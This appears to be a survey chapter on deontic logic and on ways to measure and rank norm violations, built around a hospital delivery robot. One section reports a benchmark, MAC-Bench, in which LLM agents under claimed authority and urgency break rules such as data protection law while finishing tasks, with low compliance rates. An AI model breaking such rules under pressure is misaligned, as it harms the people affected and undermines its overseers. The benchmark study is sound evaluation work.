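Constrained input/output logic also separates the facts that trigger norms from the constraints that obligations have to respect. *Deontic Reasoning Based On Inconsistency Measures* (Arieli, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three norms: keep your promise; if you keep it, don't apologise; if you don't keep it, apologise. In the example, you have broken the promise. If we enter this only as a fact, the simplest version of the logic obliges you both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it, which is the pragmatic oddity again. If we also enter it as a constraint, the logic drops the norm about keeping the promise, and only the obligation to apologise remains.

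In the robot example, the constraint is the map, $delivered\to zone$, and the cautious and bold readings give the same answers as before. The drawback of treating norms as rules is that an obligation becomes the output of a procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is then unclear how to handle sentences that mix obligations with other claims, such as the belief that murder is wrong and sometimes done.

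### Letting one norm take priority

On either reading, the robot still has to choose between T1 and T2. Hansen's *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives* starts from the idea that an agent facing conflicting norms can at best follow a maximal subset of them, and examines how priorities could determine the right subset. If the ban matters more, the robot should follow the subset containing N1 and stay at the depot. If the medicine matters more, the robot should cross.

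*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) lists three heuristics that designers of multi-agent systems commonly use to decide which norm takes priority: prefer the most specific norm, the most recent one, or the one from the highest authority. Specificity doesn't help the robot, since neither of its orders covers a special case of the other. Recency and authority can give different answers. If the head of safety issued the ban last year and a nurse asked for the medicine this morning, the robot should deliver it under the recency rule but not under the authority rule. Ju and Liu, in *Prioritized Imperatives and Normative Conflicts*, focus on authority and give a formal account of how orders from people of different ranks change what the addressee should do.

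Priorities become harder to apply when norms are conditional. One example is the "order puzzle", which Hansen mentions. In one version, a captain orders a soldier to turn on the heating, a major orders the soldier to keep the window closed, and a colonel orders the soldier to open the window if the heating is on. The colonel outranks the major, who outranks the captain.

Suppose the soldier always carries out the highest-ranking order that currently applies. The heating is off, so the colonel's order doesn't apply yet. The soldier keeps the window closed and turns on the heating. Now the colonel's order applies, and the soldier is already disobeying it. He could have disobeyed only the captain by leaving the heating off, or only the major by turning it on and opening the window. If we compare whole outcomes, he should leave the heating off, because this breaks only the lowest-ranking order.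 But the colonel never objected to the heating, so one could also think the soldier should turn it on and open the window.

### Is the losing norm suspended or violated?

Suppose the hospital decides that the delivery takes priority. When the robot crosses, N1 could be suspended, in which case the robot has not violated it, or it could still be in force. The approaches differ on this:

| Approach | Status of N1 when the robot delivers | Violations of N1 in T2 | Violations of N1 in T4 |
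|---|---|---|---|
| Remove norms until no conflict remains | No longer on the list | 0 | 0 |
| Treat the delivery as an exception | Suspended | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious reading | Not obligatory by itself | 0 | 0 |
| Bold reading, or Goble's P | In force | 1 | 3 |

Ranking maximal consistent sets of norms by priority is compatible with either answer. The ranking determines which norms the robot should follow, but the designers can still check the trace against the full list afterwards.

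The first three rows would make T4, in which the robot spends three steps in the zone, as good as T2. That is a bad result for a violation ranking, because the reasons for staying out of the zone still apply to a robot carrying medicine. The designers could narrow the exception to a single step, which would make the other two steps in T4 violations. But they would have to work out such limits in advance for every conflict.

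Suspension does suit some cases. Parent suspends the general rule of etiquette when a more specific one overrides it, and people who eat asparagus with their fingers have nothing to regret. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether it would have been better if the agent could have obeyed both norms. A second corridor would have improved the hospital, so N1 still matters when the robot crosses. Suspension fits the asparagus case because a way of eating it with cutlery would not improve the dinner.

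### Moral residue

Philosophers also disagree about whether a person who faces a conflict between obligations and does the best thing available has still violated one. The part of the overridden obligation that remains after the choice is called *moral residue*.

Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that an obligation can survive being overridden by another. He compared conflicting obligations to conflicting desires rather than conflicting beliefs. If you act on one of two conflicting desires, you may still miss what the other would have brought you, whereas giving up a belief as false leaves nothing to regret. Similarly, people who are convinced that they acted for the best can regret what they had to leave undone. Williams concluded that both obligations were real, and he rejected the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both.

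In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that dilemmas don't show that a moral code is inconsistent. She compared such a code to a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules work until a high red card meets a low black one. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which everyone can obey all of them. The robot's norms meet this standard because a world with a second corridor is possible. Marcus thought that guilt over an unavoidable breach could be appropriate, and that it gives people a reason to arrange their lives so that fewer conflicts arise.

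The main reply comes from W. D. Ross, who distinguished prima facie duties from what one ought to do all things considered. Pietroski's *Prima Facie Obligations, Ceteris Paribus Laws in Moral Theory* describes Morty, who has promised to meet a friend at the station by three o'clock. On the way he sees a seriously injured child, and helping the child will make him late. On Ross's view, the promise counts in favour of going to the station, but the child's need outweighs it. Morty's only duty all things considered is to help, so he violates nothing by helping.

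Knoks discusses a similar case, in which keeping a dinner appointment would mean letting a child drown. If each principle by itself settles what you ought to do, the case is a tragic dilemma in which you fail whatever you do. This conflicts with the strong intuition that saving the child is simply right. Treating the principles as contributing reasons avoids the dilemma.

Ross can also explain some of the residue. He thought that someone who breaks a promise for a good reason should feel compunction, though not shame, and should make it up to the other person. Regret is in any case weak evidence of a violation, since a driver who hits a pedestrian through no fault of their own may feel terrible too.

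Ross's reply is most convincing when one duty clearly outweighs the other. Some philosophers reserve "dilemma" for conflicts in which neither obligation overrides the other, such as a conflict between two equally serious promises. A follower of Ross could then take the cautious reading, that you have a single duty to keep one promise or the other. Williams and Marcus would take the bold reading, that you have two duties and will violate one.

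A violation ranking depends less on this dispute than one might expect. Even if N1 is only a prima facie duty, it still counts more heavily against three steps in the zone than against one. The ranking can include the breach without implying that anyone deserves blame. The dispute matters more for norms that a violation triggers. If the hospital requires the robot to report every violation of N1, then on Ross's view the robot might never report a justified crossing. The hospital can avoid the question by requiring the robot to report every entry into the zone, just as N2 requires the horn on every entry.

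### Measuring the conflict in a set of norms

Arieli and colleagues measure how much conflict a set of norms contains. Their measures use *minimal conflicts*, which are sets of norms that conflict with one another or with the constraints, but would stop conflicting if we removed any one norm. They adapt six measures from research on inconsistent databases and other collections of statements.

One of their examples has three norms, which we can turn into orders for the robot: keep out of the zone, enter it and fetch a chart, and enter it and collect a sample. The first order conflicts with each of the other two, so there are two minimal conflicts. The last two columns of the table show what happens if we add a constraint that the robot enters the zone, or one that it keeps out.

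| Measure | N1, N2 and N3 | Three orders | Three orders, robot enters | Three orders, robot keeps out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if there is any conflict, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of minimal conflicts | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Number of norms in at least one minimal conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of 1/size over all minimal conflicts | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximal consistent sets, plus norms that the constraints alone rule out, minus 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
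| Fewest norms to remove to end all conflict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Arieli and colleagues use these numbers to recommend actions. One rule recommends an action if a constraint against it would increase the measure. A constraint against entering raises the measure, the smallest number of norms that must be removed, from 1 to 2, so the rule recommends entering. The robot then breaks one order instead of the two it would break by keeping out. The cautious reading recommends neither action, because one maximal consistent set contains the ban and the other contains the two orders to enter.

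Other combinations work badly. Suppose we recommend whatever lowers the number of norms in a minimal conflict. Entering lowers it from 3 to 1 and keeping out lowers it to 2, so we would recommend both. To identify such failures, Arieli and colleagues propose sixteen postulates for a good measure, including that adding a constraint should never reduce the amount of conflict and that a statement and its negation should not both reduce it. The number of norms in a minimal conflict violates both postulates, while the minimum number of norms that must be removed to resolve the conflict satisfies all sixteen.

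That result holds when the robot's conduct is added as a constraint. Adding it as a fact works less well, because facts only trigger norms. If the only norm is to deliver, the fact that the robot doesn't deliver triggers nothing, so the measure stays at 0 and the method doesn't recommend delivering. Instead, adding facts favours situations in which no conflicting norms apply. If a nurse's call triggered two incompatible orders, the method would recommend that no nurse call, which closely resembles the fallacy of the prohibited exception.

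Even the best of the six measures depends on how people write their norms. If the hospital combined its two orders to enter the zone into a single order, "enter the zone, fetch the chart and collect the sample", there would be one order on each side and no recommendation, even though the errand would be the same. The measure also can't be used to choose between N1 and N3, because the robot has to give up one norm either way.

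Arieli and colleagues leave for future work how to measure each norm's contribution to conflict, but they suggest counting the minimal conflicts it belongs to. In the example with three orders, the ban belongs to two minimal conflicts and each order to enter belongs to one. N1 and N3 each belong to one, and N2 belongs to none. A designer revising the rules could start with the norms that have the highest counts.

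All of these numbers describe the norms in a given set of circumstances, not what the robot did. The first column of the table is the same for all five traces, and if the second corridor opened, every number in that column would fall to 0, even for a robot that ignored the corridor and trespassed. The last row is the most closely related to the traces, because on this map the robot must break at least one norm. It breaks exactly one in T1, T2 and T4, although it spends three times as long in the zone in T4 as in T2.

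## How can the degree to which one norm is violated be measured?

To rank T2 above T4, where the robot stays longer in the restricted zone, we need a violation measure. This is a function that gives the degree to which a trace violates one norm. Logicians and engineers have proposed quite a few such measures, which give different results even for traces as short as these.

### Does wrongness have degrees?

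Some philosophers would object to measuring degrees of violation at all, because they think an act is either permitted or not, so no act can be more wrong than another. Some Stoics thought that all moral mistakes are equal. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, agrees that wrongness has no degrees but argues that one wrong act can still be more *seriously* wrong than another. Similarly, a person either is or isn't over six feet tall, but someone of six foot ten is over it by more than someone of six foot one. Alastair Norcross goes to the opposite extreme from the Stoics in *Morality by Degrees* (2020), arguing that acts are fundamentally only better or worse than one another, with no line between right and wrong.

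Degrees of seriousness can also affect what someone ought to do. In an example by Frank Jackson, a doctor can choose between three treatments. One of the first two would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor doesn't know which. The third is safe and would cure him almost entirely. The doctor should clearly choose the third, although it is certain to be wrong relative to the facts, because one of the other treatments is better. A doctor who minimised the probability of acting wrongly would choose one of the first two and risk killing the patient. Hurka reports Peter Graham's suggestion that one can instead minimise the expected seriousness of the wrong. A planner that only maximises the probability of full compliance makes the same mistake as the doctor who takes that risk, because it would accept the chance of a serious violation to avoid a certain minor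 one.

Some moral theories don't allow a norm to be violated by degrees. On one reading of Kant, an act is wrong if a world in which everyone acted on the same principle would be self-contradictory. A world can't be slightly self-contradictory, so a lying promise to have lunch would be as serious as murder. Other theories have rules with built-in exceptions, such as "don't kill an innocent person unless this saves at least twenty lives". Breaking this rule can be more serious than breaking a rule about promises, but a doctor who kills one person to save nineteen breaks it as much as one who kills to save two. Hurka considers this an objection to such theories.

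Hurka then asks what determines the seriousness of a wrong act that also does some good. Suppose one act breaks a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, while another breaks a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1. If only the broken duty matters, the first act is worse, by 10 to 6. If the gap between the broken duty and the fulfilled one matters, the second is worse, by 5 to 4. Hurka prefers the gap for duties to do good, because somebody who saves six people when they should have saved ten has failed less badly than somebody who saves nobody. For prohibitions he proposes a mixture of the two measures. Suppose killing one person is permissible only to save twenty. Killing one to save five is then as serious as failing to save twenty people if only the broken duty matters, and as serious as failing to save fifteen if the gap matters. An equal mixture gives seventeen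 and a half. He admits that he has no decisive argument against using the gap for prohibitions too.

The broken duty alone is the better model for measuring the violation of a single norm. The robot spends one step in the zone in both T2 and T5, but it delivers the medicine only in T2. If we reduced the violation of N1 (the ban on the zone) in T2 because of the delivery, we would count the delivery twice, since N3 (the order to deliver) already covers it. Hurka also grades only acts that are wrong all things considered, whereas crossing the zone may violate N1 even when it is the right thing to do.

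### Violation, harm and blame

If two drivers do 53 where the limit is 50 and one of them hits a cyclist, both have broken the speed limit to the same degree, although only one has caused harm. A robot that crosses an empty zone without sounding its horn violates N2 even though it harms nobody.

Blame also depends on the agent's state of mind. On many views, Hurka notes, someone who kills from sadistic hatred is more blameworthy than someone who kills from excessive anger at an injustice, and ignorance or duress can reduce blame too. Guilt and punishment are therefore imperfect tests of how serious an act was. A driver doing 53 because of a faulty speedometer deserves less blame than one racing at the same speed.

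A violation measure takes only a trace and a norm as input, so if the hospital cares about injuries, it needs labels for them and probably a norm about them.

### Counting steps or visits

The easiest measure is to count either steps in the zone or visits to it. T4 has three steps in the zone and one visit. Which count is better depends on the reason for the ban. Counting steps is better if the zone is radioactive, because the time inside matters, while counting visits is better if it is a sterile room and contamination comes in whenever the door opens.

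The two counts can rank traces in opposite orders. Compare a robot that stays in the zone for three steps with one that enters, leaves and enters again:

| Behaviour | Steps in the zone | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| Inside, inside, inside | 3 | 1 |
| Inside, outside, inside | 2 | 2 |

If the degree of violation is the number of visits, a robot already in the zone can stay as long as it likes without increasing it. The robot also has a reason not to step out briefly if it will have to come back. Counting steps removes this incentive, but the count depends on how long a step is. If the engineers divide every step into ten, the robot in T4 spends thirty steps in the zone even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Measuring the time in seconds avoids this problem.

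Neither count is much use for N3, because the robot can break it only once per errand. The natural measure is how late the medicine arrives, which is undefined if it never does.

### Removing the offending steps

Counting the steps in the zone works because each of them breaks N1 by itself. Some norms concern several steps together, which makes it less obvious which steps to count. Suppose the robot must never enter the kitchen after it has been in the isolation ward, and it spends one step in the ward and then three in the kitchen. The kitchen steps seem to be the violation, but they would have been allowed if the robot had not been in the ward first.

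One answer is to ask how much of the trace we would have to delete for the rest to comply. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, call this the level of unsafety. If step $i$ lasts for a time $d_i$ and the norm has weight $c$, the deletion cost of a trace $w$ is

$$\lambda(w)=\min_{I}\ \sum_{i\in I} c\,d_i$$

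where $I$ ranges over the sets of steps whose removal leaves a compliant trace. With steps of length 1 and a weight of 1, the deletion cost for N1 is 1 in T2 and 3 in T4. For the ward and the kitchen it is 1, because deleting the single step in the ward is enough.

The idea comes from work on self-driving cars, which sometimes have to break a traffic rule to reach their destination. The algorithm in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (2013) finds a route that breaks only the least important rules, and for the shortest possible time.

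An errand of six steps has 64 sets of steps that we could delete, and every further step doubles the number. A weighted automaton avoids trying them all. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, build one from the norm's ordinary automaton by adding a choice at each step:

- *Keep*: the automaton reads the step and moves as usual, at no cost.
- *Suspend*: the automaton ignores the step and stays in its present state, at a cost equal to the norm's weight.

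In T4, the automaton for N1 reads the first step, suspends the next three and reads the last two, for a total of 3. If it read any step in the zone, it could no longer accept the trace. The deletion cost is the lowest total of any accepting run, which a standard shortest-path search can find.

The automaton must stay in the same state when it deletes a step. As printed, the construction by Reyes Castro and colleagues lets it move to any state, and this adds only 1 to the total. Suppose the robot spends two steps in the ward and then two in the kitchen. The total should be 2, because we have to delete both ward steps or both kitchen steps. But the automaton could read the first ward step normally, add 1 during the second to jump back to its starting state, and then accept the kitchen steps without adding anything. The total would be 1, because the starting state holds no record of the ward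 steps.

### Where deletion goes wrong

Deletion works better for bans than for tasks. In T1 the robot never delivers, and deleting steps cannot add a delivery to the trace. If we write the norm as "eventually deliver", the deletion cost is therefore undefined or infinite. If we instead use the violation specification for N3, which mentions the labels *start* and *end*, deleting either the first or the last step is enough, so the cost is 1. The cost would still be 1 if the robot delivered a week late, so it doesn't measure lateness.

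Researchers have handled tasks separately for this or similar reasons. In *Quantitative Formal Methods for High-level Robot Path Planning* (Tůmová, 2013), a robot earns a reward for each long-term mission it accomplishes but collects a penalty for each step that leads it to violate a safety rule. *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile, 2021) also allows substitutions, so the hospital could specify a penalty for taking the medicine to the ward next door instead of the clinic.

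Norms about changes cause a different problem, because the deletion cost depends on when the change happens. Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems*, consider a rule that a car must stay in its lane. A car drives in the left lane for 40 seconds, changes lanes once and drives in the right lane for 10 seconds. Removing the change requires deleting everything before it or everything after it, so the deletion cost is 10. If the car had made its single lane change after 25 of the 50 seconds, the cost would be 25.

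Their own measure counts each time step spent in a state that is bad in itself, but counts 1 when only the move from one state to the next is bad. Designers can therefore choose whether to count steps or visits. T4 scores 3 under "Never be in the zone", which forbids a state, and 1 under "Never go from outside the zone to inside it", which forbids a move. The two rules permit exactly the same behaviour for a robot that starts outside, so a compliance check could not distinguish them.

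Endless traces need another adjustment, because a robot that trespasses once a day forever has an infinite deletion cost. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) aims to find a formula that explains behaviour an agent has observed. A yes-or-no cost is too coarse for this, so the paper uses a discounted deletion cost, in which suspending step $t$ adds $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma=0.9$, crossing the zone at step 1, as in T2, has a cost of 0.9. If the robot waited at the depot and crossed at step 3, it would still deliver on time and the cost would fall to 0.73, even though nothing in N1 makes a later trespass less serious.

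Finally, the minimum in the definition is calculated with hindsight. A robot may have to decide in the ward whether to suspend the rule about the kitchen, before it knows whether it will be sent to the kitchen. The expected cost of its best policy for suspending steps may therefore be higher than the average deletion cost of the finished traces.

### How far over the limit?

A measure based on deletion gives the same score to a car doing 51 as to one doing 150 when the speed limit is 50. For norms about quantities, we usually want the measure to reflect the size of the excess as well.

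Signal temporal logic is a version of temporal logic in which the basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the speed $v$ is at most 50". Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009), and Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), showed how to replace the truth value of such formulas with a number called robustness. For the speed limit the rules are:

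- The robustness of $v\le 50$ at a step is $50-v$.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value from the present step on, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose a car's speeds at three steps are 48, 53 and 51. The values of $v\le 50$ are 2, −3 and −1, so the robustness of "always at most 50" is their minimum, −3. A negative robustness means that the driver broke the norm, a positive one means that the driver kept it, and zero is inconclusive. Because the size is 3, the trace would still violate the limit if each speed changed by less than 3 in either direction. This makes robustness useful when the measurements contain errors.

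Its weakness is that "always" keeps only the worst moment. Suppose the driver continues for ten more steps at 53:

| Measure | Speeds 48, 53, 51 | The same, then ten steps at 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Periods over the limit | 1 | 1 |
| Steps over the limit | 2 | 12 |
| Robustness | −3 | −3 |
| Sum of the excess | 4 | 34 |
| Average excess per step | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The deletion cost equals the number of steps over the limit. Robustness stays at −3, so an agent that has driven at 53 gains nothing by slowing down unless it would otherwise go even faster. A plain "violated" verdict has a more severe form of this problem, because it can't guide an agent after its first offence.

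The sum of the excess does rise, from 4 to 34, but it gives one step at 80 the same weight as thirty steps at 51, and most people would consider the step at 80 more dangerous. A designer could square the excess before adding, which gives 900 for the step at 80 and 30 for the thirty steps at 51. The norm doesn't determine whether squaring is the right correction. The average is worse, because the driver can lower it by continuing for an hour at 48.

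Robustness can also give odd results for conditional norms. Suppose N2 requires a horn of at least 80 decibels in the zone, and the robot's horn produces only 70. "If in the zone, sound the horn" means "outside the zone or sounding the horn", so its robustness is the larger of two numbers: minus the robot's depth inside the zone in metres, and the loudness minus 80. At a depth of 20 metres the result is −10, from the horn. At a depth of 2 metres it is −2, from the distance. The robot has reduced its measured violation of the horn norm by moving towards the edge, without making the horn any louder. Measuring depth in feet would also change the result at 2 metres.

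The labels in the robot example record only whether the robot is in the zone. If we assign 1 to true and −1 to false, every trespass has a robustness of −1, whether it lasts one step or three. To get a finer measure, the engineers would have to supply a quantity such as the distance to the boundary. Donzé and Maler also define a robustness in time, based on how far one can shift a signal earlier or later before the truth value changes. This comes closer to measuring violations of N3, since a delivery four minutes late becomes punctual if we shift it four minutes earlier.

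No single function suits every rule, so one approach is to let designers choose one for each. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, treat each rule for a self-driving car as something like its own violation metric. A speed limit can then use the summed excess speed, while a lane rule uses a count.

### Truth values between 0 and 1

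Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman take another approach in *Formally Reasoning about Quality* (2016). Their formulas have values from 0 to 1, and designers can add their own functions for combining them. One such function is a weighted average. Suppose the hospital would like the robot to sound its horn and flash a light in the zone, and considers the horn three times as important:

$$\mathsf{G}\big(zone\to(horn\oplus_{3/4}light)\big)$$

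Here $horn\oplus_{3/4}light$ is three quarters of the value of *horn* plus one quarter of the value of *light*. A robot that crosses with both gets 1, one with only the horn gets 3/4, one with only the light gets 1/4, and one with neither gets 0. Unlike robustness, this measure needs no physical quantities, so it works with ordinary labels. But "always" again takes the lowest value of any step, so a robot that crosses with only the light gets 1/4 whether the crossing takes one step or thirty.

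In another version of the logic, the value of "eventually" falls with time. If it is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, "eventually deliver" has the value 0.81 in T2, where the robot delivers at step 2, 0.66 in T4, where it delivers at step 4, and 0 in T1. This distinguishes prompt from slow deliveries, which deletion could not. However, the robot fully obeys N3 in both T2 and T4, since it delivers before the deadline. The value measures service quality, as the paper's title suggests, so a value below 1 isn't necessarily a violation.

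### Degrees of the norm itself

The grades in a graded deontic logic can measure a norm's preference or probability rather than the degree to which it is violated. Pilar Dellunde and Lluís Godo's *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics* (2008) adds two operators, $N$ and $P$, that apply to whole norms. The formula $\overline{0.8}\to N(O\neg zone)$ means that the ban on the zone has a degree of preference of at least 0.8. With $P$ in place of $N$, it means that the norm has a probability of at least 0.8.

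Such a logic is useful if the hospital considers some norms more important than others, or if the robot isn't sure which norms are in force. It doesn't rank T2 above T4, because in both traces the robot breaks the same norm with the same grade. The grades could serve as weights for combining several norms into one ranking, but each norm would still need its own violation measure.

### A benchmark for AI agents

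People who evaluate AI systems also have to choose what to count. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MAC-Bench, which tests whether agents built on large language models follow rules while doing office and programming tasks. The team extracted 847 rules from sources such as European and Chinese data protection law and generated 4,128 scenarios from them. An agent works in a simulated environment with databases and files, often under pressure, such as an urgent request that seems to come from the chief executive. An auditor, either a program or another language model, then checks a log of everything the agent did.

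For each rule $r$ that applies, the auditor sets $v_r$ to 1 if the agent broke the rule and to 0 otherwise. The violation score for the trace $\tau$ is

$$\text{Violation}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_r w_r v_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where $w_r$ is a weight for the severity of breaking rule $r$. The compliance rate is 1 minus the average of these scores.

In the experiments, the degree of violation varied widely. Without pressure, six models had compliance rates between 94.1% and 99.2%. When a request came with a claim of authority, the rates fell to between 30.1% and 78.5%. With authority and urgency combined, twelve models completed 81.5% to 98.2% of their tasks, but their compliance rates were only 18.2% to 52.1%. GPT-5 completed 98.2% of its tasks with a compliance rate of 35.2%. Compliance also varied with the software that organises the agents. GPT-4o had a compliance rate of 38.5% in a framework where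 several agents divide up the work and 72.1% as a single agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The severity of the violations is harder to determine. An agent that exports one customer's record without encryption gets the same $v_r$ as one that exports the whole database, and repeating the breach doesn't change it. Severity enters only through the weights, whose values Zhao and colleagues don't give. GPT-5's average violation score of 64.8% could therefore come from many minor breaches or from a smaller number of serious ones. It could also come from breaking every rule in about two thirds of the scenarios, or about two thirds of the rules in every scenario.

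Their additional measure, the Machiavellian Gap, is supposed to identify agents that sacrifice compliance to succeed. It is the absolute difference between the fall in compliance and the fall in success under pressure. Because the difference is absolute, an agent that kept every rule but failed at its tasks would also get a high score. A delivery robot that stays at the depot when its usual permitted corridor is closed would score as high as one that drives through the zone.

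If we apply the violation score to the robot's three norms with equal weights, T1, T2 and T4 get 1/3, T3 gets 2/3 and T5 gets 1, so T2 and T4 are tied again. The definition allows an auditor to use graded labels instead of 0 and 1, though the paper reports no results with them. The grades would need an upper limit to keep the score between 0 and 1. One could divide the number of steps in the zone by the length of the errand, which gives 1/6 for T2 and 3/6 for T4. But if errands had no fixed length, the robot could lower its score by waiting at the clinic after the delivery.

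## How can violations of several norms be combined into one ranking?

Once each norm has its own violation measure, every trace has one number per norm, and a trace that does better on one norm may do worse on another. In T1 the robot stays at the depot and breaks only the order to deliver (N3). In T4 it delivers, but it spends three steps in the restricted zone, which N1 forbids. To choose between them, we need a rule that turns these numbers into one ranking. Four simple rules are available, and no two rank the five traces the same way.

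### Four rules and five traces

The rule of inclusion, which we have already used, ranks one trace above another if the norms the robot breaks in the first are only some of those it breaks in the second. A total count adds up all the violations. A lexicographic order compares traces on the most important norm first and uses lesser norms only to break ties. The order of importance here is N3, then N1, then N2 (sound the horn in the zone). A weighted sum multiplies the number of violations of each norm by a weight and adds the results. The weights here are 2 for N1, 1 for N2 and 5 for N3.

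| Trace | N1, N2, N3 | Inclusion | Total count | Lexicographic | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: stays at the depot | 0, 0, 1 | above T5, otherwise unranked | 1 (joint 1st) | 4th | 5 (3rd) |
| T2: one step, horn on, delivers | 1, 0, 0 | level with T4, above T3 | 1 (joint 1st) | 1st | 2 (1st) |
| T3: one silent step, delivers | 1, 1, 0 | below T2 and T4, above T5 | 2 (3rd) | 2nd | 3 (2nd) |
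| T4: three steps, horn on, delivers | 3, 0, 0 | level with T2, above T3 | 3 (joint 4th) | 3rd | 6 (4th) |
| T5: one silent step, no delivery | 1, 1, 1 | below all the others | 3 (joint 4th) | 5th | 8 (5th) |

Inclusion puts T4 above T3 because the robot sounds its horn in T4. The other three rules reverse this order because the robot trespasses for two more steps. The disagreement comes from how we count trespassing, not from how important the norms are. If we counted visits to the zone instead of steps, all four rules would put T4 above T3.

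Inclusion leaves T1 and T2 incomparable, while the total count ranks them as tied. A tie implies that a missed delivery is exactly as bad as one step in the zone, so making T2 even slightly worse should put it below T1. The total count does rank T1 above T3, which is the same as T2 except that the horn is off. Under inclusion, T1 and T3 are still incomparable.

The lexicographic order and the weighted sum rank T1 and T4 differently. In the lexicographic order, a delivery outweighs any amount of trespassing, so T4 would still beat T1 if the robot spent thirty steps in the zone. With the weights above, a delivery counts as much as two and a half steps in the zone, and the robot spends three there in T4, so T1 ranks higher. Raising the weight of N3 from 5 to above 6 would make the two rankings identical, but only for these traces. If the robot spent four steps in the zone before delivering,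 the weight would have to exceed 8.

T4 and T5 tie on total count because two extra steps in the zone add as much as a silent horn and a missed delivery combined.

All four rules rank T2 above T3, and both T1 and T3 above T5. In each of these pairs, the robot does at least as well on every norm in the better trace as in the worse one, so a rule that reversed the order would be hard to defend. T2 and T4 also form such a pair, but inclusion does not capture the difference because it ignores counts. The remaining comparisons depend on how much the norms matter relative to one another.

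### Ranking by severity

Inclusion uses no information about importance, and a lexicographic order needs a complete list from most to least important. A designer may have something in between. In the approach of Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017), in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, the designer says for some pairs of norms which violation is more severe, and leaves the other pairs unranked. Let $V(w)$ again be the set of norms violated in world $w$. Then $w$ is better than $v$ if two conditions hold:

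1. $V(v)$ contains at least one norm that $V(w)$ does not.
2. For every norm in $V(w)$ but not in $V(v)$, there is a more severe norm in $V(v)$ but not in $V(w)$.

If the designer says nothing about severity, this reduces to inclusion. If the designer ranks all the norms, it becomes a lexicographic comparison of which norms are violated, without counting how often. With N3 most severe, then N1, then N2, T2 and T4 tie for first, followed by T3, T1 and T5 in that order. If the designer says only that N3 is more severe than N1, T2 still ranks above T1, but T3 no longer does, because no violation is ranked as more severe than the silent horn.

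A ranking like this must be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Gasparini and colleagues prove transitivity case by case. A shorter argument starts by restating the definition. World A is better than world B exactly when they violate different sets of norms and, among the norms that only one of them violates, B violates every norm that no other outranks.

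Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. A and C must violate different sets of norms, since otherwise A and B would each be better than the other. If A is not better than C, then A violates some norm $n$ that C does not, and no norm on which A and C differ outranks $n$.

- If B keeps $n$, then A violates it and B doesn't, although A is better than B. If B violates $n$, the same problem arises between B and C. Either way, there must be a norm more severe than $n$ on which B differs from A or from C.
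- Let $m$ be such a norm, chosen so that no other norm of this kind outranks it. A and C must agree on $m$, because it is more severe than $n$. So B differs from both of them.
- Since A is better than B, B must violate $m$. Since B is better than C, B must keep $m$. This is a contradiction.

Cycles are then impossible too, because a cycle would make some world better than itself. The first condition rules this out, since no world both violates and keeps the same norm.

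In their earlier paper on robustness, Gasparini and colleagues used a stricter definition, which required a single norm to outrank all the norms that only the better world violates. This definition isn't always transitive. Suppose norm 1 is more severe than norm 3, and norm 2 is more severe than norm 4. World C violates norms 1 and 2, world B violates 1 and 4, and world A violates 3 and 4. A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C, because neither norm 1 nor norm 2 outranks both 3 and 4. Under the later definition, each norm that only the better world violates can be outranked by a different norm.

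To compare two worlds, the program first discards the norms that both violate. It then starts from the norms that only the supposedly worse world violates and follows the severity relation downwards, collecting every norm it reaches. If the collection includes all the norms that only the other world violates, the comparison holds. The running time grows in proportion to the number of norms plus the number of severity statements. The program then assigns the numbered levels described earlier by repeatedly removing the worlds that have no better world left.

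Their main example is a harbour that a drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat guard, with an unauthorised boat in the restricted area. There are five norms:

- H1: the drone monitors the area.
- H2: if the drone doesn't, the helicopter does.
- H3: somebody intercepts the unauthorised boat.
- H4: if nobody does, somebody reports it to headquarters.
- H5: the drone's location stays secret.

Violations of H3 and H4 are the most severe, followed by violations of H2, then those of H1 and H5. The drone reveals its location if it intercepts a boat, and the helicopter can't monitor and intercept at the same time.

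| Norms violated | Level | An example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | The drone monitors and the patrol boat intercepts |
| H1, H5 | 3 | The drone intercepts and the helicopter monitors |
| H1, H2 | 4 | The helicopter intercepts and nobody monitors |
| H3 | 6 | The drone monitors, but nobody intercepts and somebody reports |
| H1, H3 | 7 | The same, except that the helicopter monitors instead of the drone |
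| All five | 15 | Nobody intercepts, reports or monitors, and the drone's location is known |

Letting the boat through violates only one norm, but it is worse than either option that violates two lesser norms. Even violating H1, H2 and H5 together leads only to level 5.

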